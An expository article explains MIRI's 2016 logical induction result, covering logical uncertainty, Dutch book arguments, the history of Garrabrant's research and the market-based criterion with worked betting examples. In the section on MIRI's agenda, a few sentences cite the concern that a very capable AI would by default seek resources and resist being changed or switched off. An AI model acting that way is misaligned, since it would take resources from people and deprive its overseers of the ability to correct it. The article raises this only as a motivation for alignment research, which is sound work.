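# Logical Induction: A Solved Problem in Agent Foundations and What It Shows About Mathematical Approaches to AI Alignment

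## What is logical uncertainty, and why did AI safety researchers study it?

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical claims that nobody has yet proved or refuted, and for improving those probabilities as proofs come in. Five researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in September 2016. MIRI aimed to keep future AI systems from doing great harm, but the method is mathematics about how to reason well when there is no time to work everything out, and it isn't specific to any AI system. It deals with logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about a claim that thinking or computing alone could settle.

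### Coins and digits

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) introduces logical uncertainty with the example of a computer that has one input wire and one output wire. An observer knows exactly which program the computer runs but not what it will output. This could be because the input depends on a coin toss the observer did not see, or because the program computes whether the 87,653rd digit of pi is even or odd, and the observer has never calculated that digit.

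Someone has to look at the coin to find out how it landed, because thinking alone can't reveal it. This is empirical uncertainty, and probability theory handles it well: Bayes' theorem gives the rule for revising a belief when an observation arrives. But a patient person with pencil and paper could work out the digit without learning anything new about the outside world.

Most real situations involve both kinds of uncertainty, and the logical kind is far more common than the example of the digits of pi suggests. MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems* gives an example from programming. Quicksort and mergesort are two standard sorting procedures, and quicksort is usually faster. Someone wants to know which will be faster on a particular dataset. Running both to find out would defeat the purpose of asking, so they have to act on what they already know.

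Mathematicians are often in this position. The twin prime conjecture, which holds that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, has not been proved. But when Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and his co-authors were tempted to raise their confidence in the conjecture. How much should they have raised it?

### Why probability theory leaves no room for it

Standard probability theory has no answer, and a short argument in the 2016 paper shows why. The argument starts by assuming that the 87,653rd digit of pi is a 7.

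If a claim about a digit of pi is true, then 1+1=2 implies it, even though the two seem unrelated. In logic, "A implies B" fails only where A is true and B is false, and a true claim about a digit of pi is true in every possibility. The laws of probability require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A, since B holds in every possibility where A holds. So a reasoner who obeys those laws must be at least as sure of the digit as of 1+1=2.

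If the claim is false, the same two steps apply to its negation, so the claim gets probability 0. The probability must therefore be 0 or 1, and nobody can tell which without finding the digit. An estimate of one in ten, which most people would think sensible, violates the rules of probability.

This argument does not apply to the coin. Even if the coin landed heads, there is a possible state of affairs in which it landed tails and 1+1 is still 2, so the implication does not hold across all possibilities and the second step cannot be applied. The digit has no such alternative, though there seems to be one to somebody who has not done the calculation.

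The assumption behind all this, that a reasoner already knows every consequence of its beliefs, is called logical omniscience. Bayesian updating relies on it, because applying Bayes' theorem requires knowing how probable the evidence would be if a hypothesis were true. As the Alignment Forum's *Logical Uncertainty* notes, that requires knowing what the hypothesis implies. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known Zhang's theorem before he proved it, so the proof would have given it nothing to update on.

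A reviewer for Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that was assessing MIRI's work, fairly objected that probability theory alone does not force the values 0 and 1. One can label one variable "the digit is a 7" and another "the digit is not a 7" and let the two vary independently. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (Soares, 2016), MIRI's Nate Soares agreed that such a distribution is allowed, but replied that it is useless for reasoning about logic because the labels no longer mean anything. Omniscience comes from coherence, the requirement that a set of probabilities agree with both the laws of probability and the logical relations among the claims. A usable theory therefore has to weaken coherence, and the hard part is doing so without abandoning it entirely.

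The problem was known long before MIRI took it up. The statistician I. J. Good had recognised it by 1950. In 1967 Leonard Savage, a founder of the modern theory of personal probability, observed that a person required to bet on a remote digit of pi would have to compute it to comply with the theory, even if the computation cost more than the prize. The philosopher Ian Hacking opened a paper with Savage's remark and called the problem entirely general.

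### Theories, proofs and what they leave open

Logicians use formal theories to state exactly what follows from what. A formal theory has a language, which is a set of symbols with rules for combining them into sentences, and some sentences taken as axioms. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The only rule in the 2016 paper is modus ponens, which allows inferring B from A and "if A then B". A computer can check such a proof line by line, using only the form of the sentences.

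The standard example is Peano arithmetic, a set of axioms for the whole numbers with addition and multiplication. Its sentences are about numbers, but they can also describe what computer programs do. For example, "this program, given input 7, outputs 0" can be written as a statement about numbers. Whenever a program finishes with some output, Peano arithmetic can prove that it does. The claim about the 87,653rd digit is therefore either provable or refutable in Peano arithmetic, though the proof may be very long.

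A sentence is undecidable in a theory if the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Kurt Gödel showed in the 1930s that every consistent theory (one that never proves both a sentence and its negation) has undecidable sentences if it is at least as strong as Peano arithmetic and a computer could list its axioms. In Peano arithmetic, one such sentence expresses the theory's own consistency.

The 1+1=2 argument does not apply to undecidable sentences. A coherent reasoner may give one a probability of 40%, because the axioms are consistent with either the sentence or its negation. But a method for mathematical claims in general has to handle both decidable and undecidable sentences, and a reasoner usually cannot tell which kind an open conjecture is.

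### Dutch books

The best-known argument for obeying the laws of probability goes back to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti. It treats a person's degree of belief as a betting price, so someone who thinks a coin has an even chance of landing heads values a ticket that pays $1 on heads at 50 cents. The philosopher Alan Hájek defines a Dutch book as a set of bets bought or sold at such prices that a net loss is certain.

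The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* gives the example of an agent that believes a sentence to degree 0.51 and its negation also to degree 0.51. A bookmaker sells the agent a ticket on each, which pays $1 if that sentence is true, for $1.02 in total. Exactly one ticket pays, so the agent loses two cents either way. If the agent's beliefs obeyed the laws of probability, the bookmaker could not guarantee it a loss like this.

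Suppose a reasoner gives probability 10% to each of the ten possible values of the 87,653rd digit of pi. These probabilities add up to 100%, so a bookmaker can't exploit their sum. But a bookmaker who has calculated the digit can buy the reasoner's ticket on the correct value for 10 cents, knowing that it must pay $1. The reasoner is certain to lose 90 cents, because the digit follows from arithmetic alone. The philosopher Ellery Eells pointed out in 1990 that a bookmaker needs to know only one logical fact that the reasoner doesn't to run a classical Dutch book, a set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss. Anyone who has not deduced every logical fact therefore fails this test.

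Hacking and Eells both wanted a milder test, and "Logical Induction" (2016) supplies one by considering only betting strategies that an efficient program could produce. Roughly, a reasoner passes if none of these strategies can make unlimited money from it.

"Efficient" here is a technical term from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work problems require. It means that a program runs in polynomial time, so the number of steps it takes grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of its input, such as the square. With an input of size 100, a program that needs the square takes 10,000 steps. One that needs 2 multiplied by itself 100 times takes about 10 to the power 30 steps, or about forty trillion years at a billion steps a second. The definition is crude, since it also includes programs that need the hundredth power of their input size, which nobody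 could run. But it is standard, and it makes proofs manageable. It doesn't rule anything out for a single question, because anyone can write a program with the 87,653rd digit already typed into it. The restriction matters for an endless series of questions, because no finite list can hold all the answers.

Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, argued in 2013 that any account of logical uncertainty would have to consider computing requirements of this sort. Garrabrant and colleagues list his argument as one of their inspirations.

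### MIRI and agent foundations

MIRI's history partly explains why a group worried about dangerous AI took on a puzzle from the philosophy of probability. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000, under another name, initially to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. According to MIRI (2024), the founders assumed that greater intelligence would entail greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this was entirely wrong, and around 2003 the institute turned to what people now call AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue what their designers or users intend. From 2013 until about 2017, its main focus was agent foundations, the search for mathematical definitions of reasoning, choice and goals that would hold for any capable agent. Since 2023, MIRI has put policy and public communication ahead of research.

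The plan for the agent foundations years is a technical agenda by Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. Their starting point is that nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so that a very capable system would by default have reasons to acquire resources people are using and to resist attempts to change it. They picked six areas to work on:

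- Realistic world-models. The standard theory of learning puts the learner outside the world it observes, whereas a real agent is a part of that world, running on hardware inside it.
- Decision theory. A deterministic program will take exactly one action. To choose well it must ask what would happen if it took another, and nobody has a satisfactory account of what that question means.
- Logical uncertainty.
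- Reasoning about smarter successors, which the agenda calls Vingean reflection after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a more intelligent agent cannot check its every move in advance. If it could, the new agent would not be more intelligent.
- Error tolerance. Programmers will make mistakes, and a system ought not to have incentives to stop them from correcting it or switching it off.
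- Value specification. If the training examples show happy people and label them "good", a system may learn to value human-shaped things that mimic happiness.

Soares and Fallenstein wanted problems on which researchers could make progress immediately, that few others were studying, that mattered for aligned systems in particular, and that people could not safely leave to AI systems later. They call program verification, the mathematical checking of software, "absolutely crucial" but left it out because a large community was already working on it.

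### From limited deduction to safe AI

The agenda's case for studying logical uncertainty begins with the limits of testing. It cites a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a search algorithm to design an oscillator circuit. The algorithm used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers, a solution it would never have found on a simulated board. A system smarter than its designers might find stranger solutions, so passing every laboratory test would be weak assurance about its behaviour outside.

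So, besides tests, Soares and Fallenstein ask for an exact statement of the problem the system is meant to solve and an explanation of why this system should be expected to solve it. The explanation has to wait until such systems exist, but work on the problem statement can start early. They use chess as their example. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal way to play, by searching the tree of all possible moves and replies. No machine can build the full tree, but programmers who know the ideal can see what a practical shortcut is approximating. Without it, Soares and Fallenstein argue, it would be hard to justify confidence in any shortcut.

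A capable agent reasons about the consequences of its plans, the effects of running a piece of software, and the implications of what it has observed. It can almost never work these out in full, so nearly all of its reasoning happens under logical uncertainty. That reasoning has to be reliable if people are to rely on the agent. Game theory, standard probability theory and Bayesian networks all assume a logically omniscient reasoner, so they gave researchers no ideal method for reasoning under logical uncertainty that a real system could approximate.

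Two of the other problem areas also seemed to need the missing theory of logical uncertainty. An agent considering whether to rewrite itself has the new program's code but does not know what that program will do. An agent considering what would happen if it acted differently is reasoning about an output that its own code will never produce.

Soares and Fallenstein anticipated the complaint that this sounds like general AI research. They conceded that a good theory might help people build any intelligent system, aligned or not. They replied that powerful systems could well be built without one, from heuristics that nobody quite understands, and that such systems would be unlikely to be alignable. Their argument depends heavily on that last claim, which outside reviewers disputed. People, after all, reason under logical uncertainty every day without a theory of it.

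The plan also didn't require future AI systems to think in formal logic. Soares wrote in 2016 that practical advanced systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based". Logic was convenient because mathematicians had already developed ways to state claims about programs exactly. A researcher studying a system that is unsure what various programs will do can write each claim as a sentence in a formal language, then ask what probability each sentence should get.

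## How precise was the problem before it was solved?

The logical induction problem was only partly precise before it was solved. It has a reputation as a sharply posed problem, and MIRI encouraged that view. When Soares announced the result in MIRI's *New paper* in September 2016, he wrote that Garrabrant had developed it in an effort to solve an open problem MIRI had described about six months earlier. But in the paper itself, Garrabrant and colleagues, including Soares, call it a major obstacle that "it's not clear what would count as a satisfactory solution". Both statements are mostly right because they are about different parts of the problem.

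### What earlier writers wanted

The people who worked on logical uncertainty before MIRI wanted different things. In 1950, Good wanted a method that a machine could carry out, and suggested a weaker kind of coherence that a limited reasoner could meet. Savage wanted sensible probabilities for remote digits of pi and a theory that took the effort of thinking into account. Hacking asked for a milder Dutch book test and proposed his own weakening of coherence.

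Daniel Garber came to the problem of logical omniscience from the philosophy of science in 1983. Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit drifts in a way Newton's theory can't explain, and physicists counted this as strong evidence for general relativity once Einstein had the theory. A perfect Bayesian could not count the drift as new evidence, because it would already have scored every possible theory against it. Garber suspected that a solution to logical omniscience would help, because the physicists had learned a logical fact, that the new theory implied the old observation.

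A programmer could not test an algorithm against any of these wishes. Haim Gaifman came closer to a precise criterion in 1964. Under his definition, an assignment of probabilities to the sentences of a formal theory is coherent if every theorem gets probability 1 and, whenever two sentences provably exclude each other, the probability that one or the other holds is the sum of their probabilities. He showed that a coherent assignment amounts to a weighted mixture of all the consistent ways to settle every sentence the theory leaves open. He also wanted a reasoner to learn from examples. As it checks more numbers and finds that every one has a certain property, the probability it gives to all numbers having that property should approach 1.

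These conditions are exact, but they describe a reasoner who has already worked out everything the axioms imply. Garrabrant later complained, in a passage that MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reprinted, that a common approach was to "change the question, assume logical omniscience" and assign probabilities only to sentences the axioms can't settle.

### Why no method could have everything

It is also impossible for any computer to meet both of Gaifman's demands. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, 2026) proves this for Peano arithmetic. The proof starts with claims of the form "some number passes this check", where a computer can carry out the check on any given number.

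If such a claim is true, Peano arithmetic proves it by producing the number, so coherence gives it probability 1. If it's false, Peano arithmetic refutes every instance, so each instance gets probability 0, and so does any finite list of instances joined by "or". Gaifman's condition sets the probability of the general claim to the limit of the probabilities of those lists, which is 0. The same argument then works for claims one layer more complicated, and so on, until every sentence of arithmetic has probability 1 if it's true and 0 if it's false.

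Alfred Tarski had proved that no formula of arithmetic picks out exactly the true sentences of arithmetic. But arithmetic formulas can describe anything a program can compute or approach through better and better guesses. So no program can even approach the probabilities Gaifman asked for.

Marcus Hutter and three co-authors encountered this limit in 2013. They wanted a distribution that learned from examples, as Gaifman had asked, and was never certain of anything without proof. They found one, but no computer can approximate it. At a MIRI workshop in July 2013, Will Sawin of Princeton and Abram Demski of the University of Southern California showed that dropping most of the coherence requirements would not solve the problem. MIRI's *New report* (2014) made their result public about seventeen months later.

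Sawin and Demski studied probabilities that a computer can approach by successive guesses and that satisfy some plausible coherence conditions. They showed that if such probabilities equal 1 for every true claim of the form "every number passes this check", then they are arbitrarily low for some short, true claims of the form "for every x there is a y that passes this check".

Here is a rough version of the argument. If a claim of the form "for every x there is a y" is false, some particular x has no y. "No y works for this x" is then a true claim of the simpler kind, so the reasoner is certain of it and gives the false claim probability 0. If every true claim of this form got a probability above 0, the true claims would be exactly the ones with probability above 0. The computer's successive guesses would then give a test for truth that computability theory rules out.

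So anyone who wanted a computable method had to give up Gaifman's learning condition. Demski had already published such a method in 2012. It draws random computer programs, treats their output as claims about which sentences are true, and keeps each claim that is consistent with those already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up among the kept claims. These probabilities are coherent, are above zero for every sentence that isn't contradictory, and can be approached by computation.

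Approaching coherent probabilities in the limit is a weak achievement, though. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel, who don't discuss MIRI's work, show that without Gaifman's condition a program can reach some coherent probabilities in the limit. But they object that at no finite stage does anyone know how close the program has come, or even whether its current guess is too high or too low. They consider such probabilities useless to finite beings. A useful theory would have to constrain the guesses along the way.

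### What MIRI's agenda asked for

MIRI's 2014 research agenda lists two technical problems under logical uncertainty. The first is how a reasoner with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over complete theories. The second is to find "a satisfactory set of priors over logical sentences" that such a reasoner can approximate. A prior is the assignment of probabilities a reasoner starts with.

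The agenda does not define "satisfactory". Soares and Fallenstein acknowledged that it was unclear which properties were desirable in a prior, or which were possible. They knew that Hutter's prior could not be approximated, and neither Demski's prior nor one by the computer scientist Paul Christiano seemed fully satisfactory to them. So if someone had proposed a correct solution in 2014, there would have been no agreed way to check it.

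### The two halves of April 2016

In April 2016, MIRI announced that its researchers had split logical uncertainty into two subproblems and could solve each one separately. The first concerned patterns in what is provable, such as the fact that the claims "this program outputs an odd number" and "this program outputs an even number" exclude each other. The second concerned patterns in how often similar claims are true, such as the fact that about a tenth of the digits of pi are 7s. A good reasoner should notice both kinds of pattern before it can settle the individual claims.

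Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, dealt with patterns in what is provable. They consider a program M that outputs a probability for any sentence on each day n, and write this as M<sub>n</sub>(φ) for a sentence φ. They call M inductively coherent if it meets three conditions:

- The probability of a plain contradiction goes to 0.
- If an efficient program generates a sequence of sentences φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, φ<sub>3</sub> and so on, and each provably implies the next, then M<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) settles down to a single value.
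- If efficient programs generate three sequences, and for every day it is provable that exactly one of that day's three sentences is true (though perhaps not which one), then the sum of the three probabilities goes to 1.

The third condition requires M to assign high probabilities to some theorems before they are proved. Suppose one sequence consists of efficiently generated theorems and the other two consist of contradictions. Exactly one sentence in each triple is true, so the sum of the three probabilities must go to 1. Since the probabilities of the contradictions go to 0, the probability of the nth theorem on day n must go to 1. This holds even if the proofs grow so fast that nobody could have found the nth one by day n. By contrast, ordinary coherence in the limit allows M to give a theorem any probability until the proof arrives.

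The algorithm that meets these conditions is a modified version of Demski's. On day n it draws 2<sup>n</sup> random programs and runs each for 2<sup>n</sup> steps. It adds a program's sentences to those already accepted unless it finds a contradiction with a proof of length up to about 2<sup>n</sup>. If some short program prints only theorems, the algorithm will almost certainly draw it once n is large. By then the algorithm also searches long enough for contradictions to have rejected any earlier program that disagrees with the short one.

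The work on frequencies began with Benford's law, the observation that in many collections of numbers of very different sizes, about 30% start with the digit 1 (the exact figure is log<sub>10</sub> 2). Garrabrant's Benford test applies the law to the Ackermann function, whose values quickly become far too large to compute. The test is that if the first digits of those values look random to any fast program, a good reasoner should give "the nth value starts with 1" a probability that converges to log<sub>10</sub> 2.

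Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, treated the general version of the problem as forecasting. Their algorithm takes in the results of small computations and uses a list of forecasters to predict large ones. They showed that the usual method, trusting the forecaster with the lowest total error so far, fails when results arrive late. Suppose someone flips a fair coin and asks for one prediction of it, then flips another and asks for ten, then a hundred for the next, and reveals each coin only after all its predictions are in. Under squared error, a forecaster who always says 50% loses a quarter of a point per prediction, while one who always says "certainly heads" loses either nothing or a full point. The latest coin accounts for about nine-tenths of all predictions so far, so every time it lands heads, the second forecaster's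 average loss falls to a tenth of a point or less. That forecaster then looks better than the first, and this keeps happening however many coins are flipped.

Their solution, an algorithm called EvOp, compares forecasters only on predictions spaced so that each result arrives before the next prediction is due. In the coin example, that leaves at most one prediction per coin. The gambler then loses half a point on average, and the honest forecaster wins. They proved that if some forecaster on the list makes the best possible predictions on part of the sequence, EvOp's predictions there become as good. They had no such guarantee where no forecaster is that good, and they called their bounds on convergence time very weak.

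Digits of pi aren't random, so it is hard to say what the correct probability for one would be. To avoid this question, Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor mostly worked with random outcomes, which do have correct probabilities, and only afterwards related their results to fixed computations.

The two algorithms have little in common, and neither has the other's main property. The modified Demski algorithm discards a program's sentences when they lead to a contradiction, but it never checks how often similar claims have come true. Garrabrant and colleagues said they had no reason to expect an inductively coherent program to assign 10% probability to "the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of pi is a 7", and that they did not yet see how to reconcile this framework with the Benford-test work. EvOp scores sequences of predictions but does not use the fact that one sentence can imply or exclude another. MIRI's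 April post therefore ended with the open problem of whether a single algorithm could have both properties.

### How Garrabrant found the criterion

Garrabrant later described his work month by month in *History of the Development of Logical Induction*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum. It shows that the research was less orderly than the announcements made it seem, and that the April post was already out of date.

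Garrabrant's first idea, around June 2013, before he had any contact with MIRI, was to repeatedly find sets of sentences whose probabilities should add up to one but don't, and adjust those probabilities until they do. That December he described it to Demski, whom he knew from his local Less Wrong meetup. Demski told him that it was either wrong or equivalent to Demski's own method, and Garrabrant says Demski was right. They worked on it together but gave up after finding that learning that A implies B could sharply lower the probability of B, when if anything it should raise it.

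Other natural ways of updating on proofs had a related problem. *All Mathematicians are Trollable*, another forum post from this line of work, starts from the fact that learning "A implies B" tends to make a reasoner less confident of A and more confident of B. For example, some people trust the axiom of choice less once they learn that it implies the Banach–Tarski paradox, in which a ball is cut up and reassembled into two balls of the same size. The post shows how someone who chooses which implications to prove can use this effect to push a reasoner's probability for a sentence as far up or down as they like.

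In August 2014 Garrabrant and Demski visited MIRI, where they discussed the one-in-ten probability for a late digit of pi. Soon afterwards Garrabrant proposed the Benford test to his local group in Los Angeles. For six months the group failed to find an algorithm that passed. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* (Garrabrant, 2015) describes one failed approach, modelled on Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction, which Garrabrant published because its failure surprised him. By March 2015 he had an algorithm that passed, which he called "really hacky and ugly".

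In May 2015 Garrabrant noticed that this algorithm didn't obviously settle on a fixed probability even for a single sentence. Demski's method did settle, but it didn't address frequencies. Garrabrant next aimed to get both at once, partly because he hoped this would force him to find something less hacky. In July he defined inductive coherence as a step toward that goal, and a couple of months later Fallenstein showed that a modified version of Demski's method had this property.

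The problem kept changing while Garrabrant worked on it. *Benford Test with Gaps* presents a version of the test that includes undecidable sentences and that no known algorithm could pass. It also proves that a stronger version is impossible. In December 2015 he wrote a harder Benford test that his current algorithm failed, and by January he had an algorithm that passed it.

While walking to work in February 2016, Garrabrant noticed that a reasoner that fails the Benford test, or fails to be coherent in the limit, can lose unlimited money to a gambler. The gambler starts with a finite amount, sees the reasoner's probabilities each day, and can bet at those prices whenever he wants. A reasoner that no such gambler could exploit would pass the Benford test and be coherent in the limit. Garrabrant told everyone at the office, and his colleague Jessica Taylor pointed out that they could consider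 only gamblers whose bets change continuously with the prices. The same day, the two of them showed that it was possible to set prices that no continuous gambler could exploit. Garrabrant writes that "the meat of logical induction" was done at that point. They spent six months cleaning up the theory, and for much of that time were not sure they wanted to publish it.

MIRI presented the combination of the two properties as an open problem in April 2016, about two months after Garrabrant and Taylor had the core of the answer. These dates come from Garrabrant's memory, and he seems to have corrected the February one after a reader questioned it, but it fits the entries around it. The April post alone therefore cannot show that the problem was stated before it was solved.

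"Open Question 2" in an August 2015 forum post, also part of the *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* series, was whether a predictor exists that is uniformly coherent (the earlier name for inductively coherent) and also passes a generalised Benford test. Both conditions already had mathematical definitions, six months before the walk to work. It's fair to say that Garrabrant wrote down a precise question in public and then answered it.

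But there was little reason to want Open Question 2 answered for its own sake. An algorithm can pass the original Benford test with log<sub>10</sub> 2 hard-coded into it, as Garrabrant noted when he introduced the test in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty*. He wanted an algorithm that passed "in a natural way", but he never defined that. A clumsy combination of his two methods might have technically answered the question, but I doubt anyone would now cite it as a breakthrough.

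### The seventeen wishes

The list that *Logical Induction* offers in place of a definition came last of all. It sits near the start of the September 2016 paper, where Garrabrant and colleagues collected seventeen desiderata, properties that people had wanted from a good method, and stated them informally. They fall into rough groups:

- Logic. A computer can carry out the method; the beliefs would become coherent given unlimited time; and they are roughly coherent before then. Good and Gaifman are the main sources.
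- Frequencies. A reasoner with nothing better to go on uses the rate at which similar claims are true, as Savage wanted. It is also calibrated, so that about 30% of the claims it gives 30% are true.
- Learning. The reasoner avoids extreme confidence without proof. It gives some probability to every consistent theory whose axioms a program could list, and with enough time it predicts as well as Solomonoff's ideal predictor. It roughly follows Bayes' theorem, grows certain of a general claim as the instances pile up, and gives a new theory credit for explaining old evidence.
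- Self-knowledge. The reasoner knows what it knows, and expects its later beliefs to be more accurate than its current ones.
- Use. Nobody can run a Dutch book against the reasoner in practice. The method runs fast enough to be useful and spends its effort on claims that matter for a decision. It also gives sensible answers about what would follow if, say, Fermat's last theorem were false.

Nobody could have used this list as a specification, because no reasoner can satisfy computability, coherence in the limit and Gaifman's learning condition at once. Garrabrant and his co-authors also weren't sure that a reasoner should always know what it knows. They designed their algorithm to satisfy only two of the seventeen, computability and resistance to Dutch books, and then proved that ten others follow.

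Resistance to Dutch books was an old goal, and Hacking had asked for a weaker betting test in 1967. But Open Question 2 and the April 2016 post don't mention betting, and one commenter on Garrabrant's history called the jump to markets the most "non sequitur" part of the story. Garrabrant had defined provable patterns and frequencies in advance and said he wanted both from one algorithm. He found the criterion, the part people now value most, together with the answer. The main evidence that it was the right criterion is that so many other desired properties follow from it, which he and his colleagues learned only after they had written it down and started proving theorems.

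## What does the logical induction criterion require?

The logical induction criterion requires that no efficient betting program can make unlimited money from a reasoner's probabilities while putting only a limited amount at risk. Garrabrant and colleagues make this exact by defining what the bets are about, what a betting program may do, and how to count its winnings while most of the bets are still open.

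### Sentences as shares

Each sentence of a formal language has an imaginary share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A pricing is a program that gives every sentence a price between 0 and 1. A market is a computable sequence of pricings, one for each day.

The price of a sentence φ on day n, written P<sub>n</sub>(φ), is the reasoner's probability for φ on that day, and the reasoner will buy and sell shares of φ at that price.

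Garrabrant and colleagues picture the reasoner filling in a large spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. Writing its beliefs down separates what the reasoner believes today from what it could work out with more time. Most people, for example, know at once that "1+1+1+1 is even" is true, but have to stop and count when given a much longer string of ones. A reasoner that spots the pattern in these strings can fill in many cells at once.

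The idea of getting beliefs from a betting market is older than logical induction. In 2012, Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock used such a market to design a learning algorithm that bets on events. Garrabrant and his co-authors describe their result as an extension of that idea to every sentence of a formal language.

### What counts as possible on a given day

The market runs alongside a deductive process, a program that outputs a finite set of sentences each day and never retracts any. D<sub>n</sub> is the set of all sentences it has output by day n. In the standard example, D<sub>n</sub> contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic that has a proof of at most n characters. Another example is mathematicians submitting machine-checked proofs to an official database.

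On most days, most sentences are neither proved nor refuted, so traders' shares in them need to be valued some other way. The 2016 paper uses worlds, which are assignments of true or false to every sentence. These assignments only have to follow the rules for words like "not", "and" and "or", so a world can't make both a sentence and its negation true. The plausible worlds on day n are the ones that make everything in D<sub>n</sub> true. A world that makes "1+1=2" false, or makes the 87,653rd digit of pi both a 7 and an 8, can therefore be plausible until the deductive process outputs something that conflicts with it.

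Logicians usually reserve the word "world" for something fully consistent. The looser notion is useful here because a program can check whether a labelling of a finite list of sentences fits D<sub>n</sub> by going through a finite truth table. No program can check in general whether a labelling is consistent with everything that Peano arithmetic implies. The plausible worlds therefore include many impossible ones, whose contradictions nobody has yet derived.

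### Traders

A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The strategy for day n consists of finitely many sentences and a formula for how many shares of each to buy, where a negative number means selling. The formulas can use any prices up to and including that day's, but they must be continuous functions of those prices because the pricing algorithm depends on this restriction. Selling a share means receiving its price now and owing $1 if the sentence is true, so a trader can sell shares it doesn't own.

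Suppose a trader compares the prices of φ and "not not φ", which are true in exactly the same worlds. It buys the cheaper one and sells the more expensive one, trading a number of shares equal to the price difference in dollars. If φ costs 40 cents and "not not φ" costs 50, it buys a tenth of a share of φ for 4 cents and sells a tenth of a share of "not not φ" for 5. The two holdings cancel out in every world, so the trader keeps a cent without needing to know what φ is about.

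The 2016 paper gives the example of a trader that understands basic arithmetic and is sceptical of a market's confidence in Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

| Sentence | Price | Order | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1+1=2 | 90 cents | buy 4 | $3.60 |
| 1+1≠2 | 5 cents | sell 3 | −$0.15 |
| Goldbach's conjecture | 98 cents | sell 1 | −$0.98 |

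The whole order costs $2.47. Any order in any market is worth what it costs at that day's prices, so a trader can only gain or lose when its holdings are valued some other way. The logical induction criterion uses their value in each plausible world. If 1+1=2 is true and Goldbach's conjecture is false, the four shares are worth $4 and the trader is up $1.53. If both are true, the trader owes $1 on Goldbach's conjecture and is up 53 cents. But until the deductive process outputs "1+1=2", there are also plausible worlds in which that sentence is false. In the worst of these, the four shares are worthless, the trader owes $3 on "1+1≠2" and $1 on Goldbach's conjecture, and it is down $6.47.

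### Exploitation and the criterion

Let T<sub>i</sub> stand for everything a trader buys, sells and pays on day i. Its total position after day n is T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>, and each world W puts a value on that position. Exploitation depends on the set of all such values, for every day and every world that was plausible on that day:

{ W(T<sub>1</sub> + T<sub>2</sub> + … + T<sub>n</sub>) : n is any day, W is any world plausible on day n }

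A trader exploits the market, relative to a deductive process, if this set is bounded below but not above. This means the trader's losses never exceed some fixed sum, even in the worst plausible world, while its possible gains have no fixed limit.

Suppose a market prices "1+1=2" at 50 cents every day, a trader buys one share every day, and the deductive process outputs the sentence on day 11. By day 10 the trader has spent $5. It is up $5 in plausible worlds where the sentence is true and down $5 in those where it's false. On day 11 the worlds where it's false are no longer plausible. The trader is now up $5.50 in every plausible world, and it gains another 50 cents each day as long as the price stays the same. It never risked more than $5 and its gains have no limit, so it exploits the market.

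A market satisfies the logical induction criterion relative to a deductive process, and is called a logical inductor, if no efficiently computable trader exploits it relative to that process. In slides for an August 2016 talk, Garrabrant and colleagues wrote the criterion as a requirement that any efficient trader whose lowest plausible worth is above minus infinity must also have a highest plausible worth below plus infinity.

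The definition does not mention accuracy or calibration, or describe a method for setting prices. The paper separately gives an algorithm showing that a computable market can meet the criterion.

### Why the traders must be efficient

A trader runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes to work out its strategy for day n is at most some fixed power of n. On day n, such a trader has time to compute the nth digit of pi, but no known method would let it compute the 2<sup>n</sup>th digit quickly enough.

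Without some limit like this, no computable market could satisfy the criterion. A market is a program, so a trader with unlimited time could run it to learn each day's prices before placing its orders. The trader could then bet on the sentence "The price of this sentence today is below 50 cents," which logicians can write in arithmetic using a standard technique. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and the trader buys a share. Otherwise the sentence is false and the trader sells one. Either way, it gains at least 50 cents. If it waits for the deductive process to settle each bet before placing the next, it never risks more than 50 cents, and its winnings grow without limit.

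An efficient trader can't do this if the market's program takes too long for it to run. Restricting traders to efficient ones therefore lets a market avoid exploitation by doing more computation than any of them can.

The criterion could set a limit on traders other than polynomial time. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) call the polynomial-time limit "not crucial to the definition" in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter account of the same result. A market that only had to withstand linear-time traders could run faster, but it would miss patterns that take longer to detect.

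### Why losses must be bounded and gains unlimited

Without the limit on losses, every market would fail the criterion. Suppose a sentence is undecidable and its price is 40 cents. A trader that buys a share every day gains 60 cents a day in the worlds where the sentence is true and loses 40 cents a day in the others. A trader that sells a share every day has the opposite results. Both kinds of world stay plausible forever, so both traders have unlimited possible gains. Changing the price doesn't help, because it raises one trader's possible gains by as much as it lowers the other's. Neither trader has found a mistake in the price, and the limit on losses rules out both.

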